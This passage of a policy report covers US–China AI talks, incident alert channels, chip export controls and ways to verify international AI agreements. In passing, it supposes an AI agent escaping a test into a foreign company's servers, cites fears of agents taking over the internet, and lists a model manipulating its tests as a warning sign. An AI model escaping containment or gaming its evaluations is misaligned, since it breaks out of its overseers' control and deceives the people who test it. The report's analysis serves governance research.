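Other Americans want more, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who asked the Security Council for common standards and cooperation between rivals. Three states have passed their own frontier AI laws. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that California could start cooperating with China while Washington moved slowly, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. California could exchange test methods with China, but the US Constitution bars it from making treaties. Trump's party lost ground in the November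 midterm elections. A Congress less friendly to him may want stricter safety rules, but it may equally want stricter limits on selling chips to China.

### China: human control, the UN and its own chips

Xi Jinping says AI must always remain under human control. Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. China wants AI governance centred on the UN, where it has many partners and the United States can't exclude it.

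Chinese officials talk most about exclusion. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

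China is preparing to do without foreign suppliers. Chinese commentators argued in July that more American curbs would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). In November, Bessent described the same push from the American side. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training a frontier model, so this is only partial independence.

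Appeals to shared wealth can be consistent with a drive for self-sufficiency. A country that expects others to cut it off has reason to want both a rule against doing so and a domestic supply in case the rule fails.

It is harder to tell how much restraint China would accept. Its law already requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, so its government does not object in principle to checking models first. But those assessments are largely about content, including political content. Neither Xi's formula nor Mao's answer includes access to Chinese models for foreign evaluators or a specific limit that Chinese developers would have to observe. A sceptic could add that a country gives up little by calling for shared control while it is behind.

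### How the US–China channel began

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and announced new channels for consultation. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how promising these channels were. In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official talks on AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a communication channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

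Two days before those talks, CNN published a story about a near miss at sea, retold in 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. That spring, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the case. Neither government has linked the story to the talks, so the timing may be a coincidence.

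Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
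| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". In Xinhua's account of the November meeting, Trump asks for cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi talks about artificial intelligence. The wording matters because no superintelligence in the ordinary sense exists yet, so a literal reader could conclude that the channel covers nothing. The two texts agree on the substance, and their omissions are more important than the differences between them.

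### What should set off an alert?

Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. According to the Huxiu commentary, which is only tentative evidence, the two countries mainly disagreed over who decides which incidents count, and China did not want one side to decide alone. Yuyuan Tantian, which is close to China's state broadcaster and had talked to people on the Chinese negotiating team, expected the two countries to discuss definitions at the November exchange. It wanted them to agree on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report.

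If criminals used an open Chinese model to attack an American power company, Bessent would probably want China to treat it as a serious incident. China could answer that it was a crime committed with a tool anyone can download. If an American AI agent escaped from a test into a Chinese company's servers, each government might well make the argument the other had made in the first case.

One possible rule would require each government to warn the other whenever an AI system from its territory entered a network in the other country without permission and no person had directed that step. The governments would not have to decide who was to blame. The rule would cover the escaped agent but leave the criminals to the police. It would still depend on companies to report such incidents, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took days to disclose its part in the break-in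 at Hugging Face.

The cargo ship is a different kind of case because the danger came from people who believed a false report, not from an AI system that escaped or attacked something. A direct line between the two armed forces would have been more useful than an alert about a model. The governments also agreed in September to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

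### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, with an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

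Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said one result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's account includes Xi's general line on human control but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

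Bessent's wording could mean two quite different rules. He referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "no major military operation" starting without a human. Under the first rule, a person would have to approve each shot fired by a ship's automatic defence against missiles, which is impossible in the time available. Under the second, the system could fire without further approval once a person had ordered the operation. Either rule would go further than the 2024 understanding between the two countries' presidents, which covered only nuclear weapons. But even the stricter one might not have protected the cargo ship, since people took part in that operation from the start.

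It is unclear whether the separate exchange on AI due that month took place. Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's later remarks mention one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month. The leaders may have regarded their own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without publicity. Neither government has announced an agreed definition of an incident.

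Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, and thinks current American policy is the obstacle. Bessent has offered to compare how each side tests models before release, which is close to what Abiri wants discussed, but comparing methods would not oblige a company to use any of them.

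The talks also depend more on the trade relationship than a safety agreement should. Bessent and He run them alongside tariff negotiations, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Economic officials meet often and have the leaders' attention, which probably helped start the dialogue, but a dispute over farm products could end it. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

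### Chips and the rule of 19 November

On the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, a new American export rule took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Under earlier controls, Chinese developers could not import the best Nvidia chips, but they could still rent the same chips in other countries.

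Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). By early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026).

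The hardware gap is already large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If both sites ran equally efficiently, a job that took Colossus 2 a month would take Huawei's site about 14 months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

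Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this suggests. In early 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by Huxiu. With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The test measures which answers people like, so a model can score well and still be far behind at research or hacking. Chinese developers have also had ways to make up for weaker hardware. They have rented chips abroad and, according to American officials, trained models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

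Export controls get in the way of shared safety goals partly because they are not open to negotiation. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept them off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. The United States therefore can't offer China what it probably wants most in exchange for limits on dangerous models. New curbs also make it harder for Chinese officials to argue at home that the Americans want safety for everyone. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new curbs among the threats to the improved relationship between the two countries.

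Still, China kept talking to the United States. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Chinese officials attended the New York talks less than two weeks later. Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department announced new restrictions. The controls have not prevented a dialogue or an incident channel, but these require very little of China, much less than limits on its developers would.

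### Does a wide lead make it safer to slow down?

Supporters of export controls can argue that a wide lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety research and still be in front, which would be impossible with a lead of two weeks. Dario Amodei's plan for democratic countries to slow down as far as their lead allows depends on this. If Moonshot's fears are right, the November rule could add to the time available.

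Opponents reply that the follower has no reason to accept limits that keep it behind. It will suspect that the leader wants to make its advantage permanent, and will try to catch up before it signs anything.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of slowdown. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a scale of AI capability, the follower scores 80, and each gains 10 points a year.

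| Limit | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Both advance at half speed | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Neither may go above 110 | 110 | 100 | 10, and none a year later |
| The leader pauses alone | 100 | 100 | None |

A wide lead makes it easier for a country to slow down alone but harder for the two sides to agree on slowing down together. The leader can pause alone for almost two years without falling behind, and a wider lead would let it pause for longer. In a joint slowdown, half speed suits the leader because it keeps all of its advantage, whereas the follower would rather have a ceiling, which lets it catch up in three years. If the gap were only 2 points, the choice between these rules would hardly matter to either side.

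The nuclear record fits this fairly well. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But the Soviet Union had accepted a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, while it was still far behind in warheads. The ban still allowed underground tests, so it did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up. China might similarly accept a ban on AI help with biological weapons, or a duty to report escapes, long before it accepts a limit on training.

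A more immediate weakness in the argument for a wide lead is that it depends on the leader using the lead for safety. Bessent and Trump describe the lead as something to keep. Supporters have in mind uses like Anthropic's six-week delay, but Anthropic chose that itself, and the government has not asked other companies to do the same. Without such a policy, export controls slow China down but leave American developers free to go as fast as before. The controls might then reduce the danger from Chinese models, while making a joint limit somewhat less likely, but they would do nothing about the danger from American ones.

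### What the middle powers can offer or withhold

The European Union has the most direct influence, through its market of about 450 million people. Under its AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. A developer can avoid the fine by staying out of the EU market, and some companies have held products back. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed European competition law. Europeans then go without the product, so excluding a developer harms them as well as the company.

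If the middle powers acted together, leaving would be more expensive. The combined economies of the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada are about as large as the American economy. So far, though, they haven't even all joined the leaders' call for human control. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, contains no penalties.

A few places also control steps in making chips that nobody else can easily replace.

| Who | What others need | What limits its use |
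|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips, which no other company makes | The machines contain American parts, so Washington has a say too |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and most of the world's light-sensitive chemicals for chips | Its companies would lose sales, and it relies on American protection |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips use | The same, and its companies also have factories in China |
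| Taiwan | The factories that make Nvidia's best chips | It depends on the United States for its defence |

These suppliers could in theory stop the race by themselves, but the Netherlands and Japan have used their position mostly to join American controls on China, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan threatening the country that arms it. A threat to withhold chips from everyone would also hurt the supplier's own industry long before it changed anyone's AI policy. Suppliers could more plausibly ask for something modest, such as a seat in talks on AI incidents, in return for cooperation that Washington already wants. The American supply-chain agreement with nine countries may give its members an opening to do this, but it may also make them less acceptable to China as go-betweens, given what Mao said about exclusive circles.

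Britain's influence comes more from knowledge. In 2024 its AI safety institute and the American one jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Developers cooperate partly because the British institute's staff can find problems that their own teams miss. But access is voluntary, so the government can't insist on it, and if the institute finds a dangerous ability, it can warn people but not block the release. Canada, which has a smaller institute and well-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, has the same difficulty.

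A middle power can also bring the United States and China together for talks. Britain hopes to do this when it chairs the G20, although the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A treaty limiting AI training would almost certainly fail there. An agreed definition of an AI incident would have a better chance, because the two governments have already promised each other a channel that needs such a definition to work.

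## How compliance with shared goals could be verified

How well compliance could be verified depends first on what the states have promised. Even if the United States and China agreed on what counts as an AI incident, each would depend on the other to report its own. Stricter goals make this problem worse, because a state gains more by secretly breaking a limit on training than by hiding an accident.

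### From a published policy to a missing ability

A promise to publish a safety policy is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the company has published one. Checking whether the company follows it requires access to internal records. California's law requires companies to publish a safety policy and follow it. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect the state's choices in applying the law to matter around the world.

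A test result is somewhat harder to verify. An outside evaluator can repeat the test with the same set-up, but must also confirm that the company tested the same model it uses. This is awkward between rival states because the evaluator needs access to a model that its own government might want to copy.

The size of a training run is harder again. It is roughly:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

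A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. An inspector can count the chips and compare their electricity use with the claimed work. It is harder to show that these chips did nothing else and that no chips elsewhere contributed to the run.

A halt comes fourth, although it is easy to check that a single data centre is off. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to power off their chips whenever other methods gave too little assurance, and inspectors or approved devices would continually check that the chips stayed off. But the draft lets people keep using existing AI, which can run on the same chips as training. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work at every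 known site, and also confirm that no training was happening anywhere else.

The hardest claim to verify is that no model in a country has a prohibited ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A test can reveal the ability, but a model may have it even if the test doesn't reveal it. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British AI institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. This is one reason to limit the size of training runs rather than what models can do, even though size is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

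### Six ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing facilities | What a state says it has | Whether the list is complete | States could start now |
| Chip counts and supply records | How many chips exist, and often who owns them | What the owners do with them | Feasible now for new chips, less so for old ones |
| On-site inspection | Whether a known site matches its declaration | What happens at unknown sites | Visits are possible now; instruments that check computations need years of work |
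| Resident evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | What other companies do | Anthropic has promised them access |
| Whistleblower protection | Violations that insiders know about | Compliance, since silence proves little | Ready now |
| National intelligence | Large sites, big purchases and sometimes intentions | Evidence that a government can safely show to others | Already in use |

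A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives verifiers a claim to check using other methods. Most of these methods focus on computing power because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, it is measurable and concentrated in a few companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. They divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They consider the first two technically feasible because, as a last resort, inspectors could have a site's power cut and governments could halt chip production. Finding undeclared chips is much harder under a lower treaty limit, since small data centres look like ordinary buildings. The eight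 proposals cover this task less.

Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of all these chips. Governments could do better with sales records, building permits and interviews, but even a count that missed 1 per cent would leave out about 200,000 chips.

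Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed in the earlier example, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A treaty with such a low limit would therefore have to rely mainly on chip records and people. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to police, but it would allow larger training runs.

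Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. In a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly, each person would be less likely to report, and their decisions would not be independent because the same fear would affect them all.

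### How soon could states use these methods?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little preparation and could provide some assurance, though nobody knows how much. The other three are technical: security features in the chips themselves, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified with the technical layers, but don't expect these layers to be dependable until researchers have built them and tested them against attacks.

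*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well states could verify different types of agreement. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a project to which all of them contribute resources. States could also verify transfers of chips, or of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepts that the receiver might misuse them. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

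*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is also fairly optimistic. It says states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, though the vast majority of the methods it describes require years of research first.

These surveys are not fully independent. Miles Brundage, for example, worked on two of them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* challenges them, arguing that some of the problems may have no technical solution. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious objection to a treaty limiting frontier AI, but a weaker one to incident reports or agreed tests, which don't require anyone to give up the technology.

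Timing is a more immediate problem. Five years of work on the instruments, starting now, would end in late 2031, but Dario Amodei feared in September that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. States that wanted an agreement before the instruments were ready would have to rely on inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers, and accept more doubt about compliance. If they agreed to a halt, they could also switch chips off, which is reliable but stops useful work as well as dangerous work.

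### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

States have tried to verify limits on dangerous technology before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from several security agreements, including those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
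| What states declare | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Weapons, and plants that handle certain chemicals | Yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, which many states don't submit |
| Who inspects | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Nobody |
| How | Accounts of material, seals, cameras and visits | Routine visits, plus "challenge" inspections at short notice | States can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council |
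| What AI shares with it | A scarce physical input from few suppliers | A largely private industry with many lawful uses | Permitted and forbidden work that look alike, and a product that people can copy |

IAEA inspectors compare a state's records with the material they find, and increasingly supplement their visits with round-the-clock surveillance. Inspectors would count AI chips in a similar way. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb does not. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme away from the declared sites that inspectors visited. After discovering this in 1991, states gave the agency wider powers. AI inspectors would have the same trouble finding undeclared chips.

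Another difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons and exempts the arsenals of the five it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agreement that exempted the states leading in AI would miss most of the danger.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to inspecting companies. Inspectors visit private plants under "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment or close some rooms as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. An AI company could similarly show inspectors its chips without showing them its code. The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of another, but none has ever done so. A right to demand inspections may therefore be of little use if governments fear the diplomatic consequences of using it.

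Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent for verification. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining the convention.

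AI resembles each of these technologies at a different stage of its development and use. Training a large model requires scarce equipment, as making plutonium does. Companies then use the model in ordinary business, as they would an industrial chemical. A stolen or openly published model is closer to a pathogen, since anyone who has it can make more. The best time to check compliance is therefore before or during training.

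### When a check reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

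AI inspectors would face the same conflict. To confirm the size of a training run, they might ask how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process.

Daley thinks fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A government that fears spying provides less data, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis could make this worse because, although it detects more violations, it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

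Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that inspectors would receive only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected side could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the idea works across a whole treaty against a determined state.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have verified. It could check a company's records and report whether the company had followed the rules, without showing the records to anyone. This is the most promising proposal because neither government would have to let the other's inspectors read its code. But both would have to trust the hardware, and China would be reluctant to trust security features in American chips. Baker and colleagues would lower the stakes by monitoring only very large projects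 and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Joint experiments could show which of these ideas work before governments commit. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban before states adopted the treaty in 1996. Daley wants something similar for AI, in much shorter cycles. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a practice data centre that contains no secrets, and measure what their instruments detect and what sensitive information the instruments would reveal.

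### Warning signs and brakes without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a pact can work between countries that will never trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that they agree on signs that AI is close to being able to cause a catastrophe, such as rapid growth in the research that AI does autonomously. If the danger grew faster than the safeguards, specified work would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough if cheating is detectable and has consequences serious enough that countries are better off complying.

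The simple race from the earlier discussion of game theory shows how much detection this would take. Each state gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 4. Suppose that a rival that detects cheating in time starts racing too. If d is the chance of detection, a cheat expects:

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 when d is above one third, so even fairly poor monitoring would be enough. The table also shows what happens if the cheat loses 2 more points, for example through trade penalties, or if racing alone is worth 10. It leaves out the risk of disaster, which would make restraint more attractive.

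| Consequence of detection | Detection needed if racing alone is worth 4 | If it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival races too | 33% | 78% |
| The rival races too, and the cheat loses 2 more points | 20% | 64% |

The result supports Wagman when the winner's advantage would be modest, but it is less encouraging when governments expect AI to give the winner lasting power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to greatly amplify a state's power. The more a government believes in this potential, the closer detection has to be to certain. Daley adds that a state that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to accept monitoring.

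Inspectors also have to detect violations early. If they discover a forbidden training run only after the company has trained and copied the model, the rival finds out too late to do much about it.

A rival could see some of Wagman's warning signs much more easily than others. A sudden increase in computing power might be visible from outside, but only people inside the company would see a model trying to manipulate its tests. Wagman recognises that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states, so the two governments would need evaluators whose reports both believed. The pact could then work even if the governments did not trust each other.

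Automatic brakes would sometimes stop innocent companies. If monitors checked 100 data centres every month and 1 check in 100 gave a false alarm, this would happen about once a month. If governments had to discuss each alarm first, a guilty company could use the discussion to gain time. A short pause at the site in question, followed by a quick inspection, would be a reasonable compromise.

It is also unclear who could punish a superpower for cheating. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman previously chaired, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. Banks then become more cautious about doing business with those countries, but most of the countries listed so far have small or medium-sized economies. The United States and China could punish each other by restricting trade, but they already do this for other reasons, which leaves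 them less to threaten over AI.

### Auditing how companies build AI

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. On the numbers above, this is true only if each side is likely enough to detect cheating or thinks racing is dangerous enough. Verification can make detection more likely, but it doesn't convince a government that racing is dangerous.

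*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Rules about the process have a large advantage, because an auditor only has to confirm that the company took each required step, rather than prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

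Process rules can be verified, but only with far more access than most governments have offered foreigners. For example, Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. Auditors inside a company could see when training ended and which models the researchers used afterwards, though they would also need chip records to be confident that the company had shown them all its projects. The wait would be almost impossible to verify from outside, because a model that serves customers and one that helps researchers can run on the same chips.

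Under the White House Accord, each company's outside auditor or evaluator reports to a committee of the company's board. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept this as independent proof that an American company had kept an international agreement, and the US government would be just as doubtful of an auditor chosen by a Chinese company. The two governments could appoint auditors jointly or allow in each other's auditors, but either choice would bring back the conflict over secrets.

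Allies could try such audits sooner, since they already share sensitive information. American and British evaluators could extend their joint tests to check whether a company followed its own safety procedures. The United States and China could more realistically begin by comparing testing methods, as Scott Bessent has offered. Auditors can't confirm that a company tested its model properly until both governments agree on what a proper test is.
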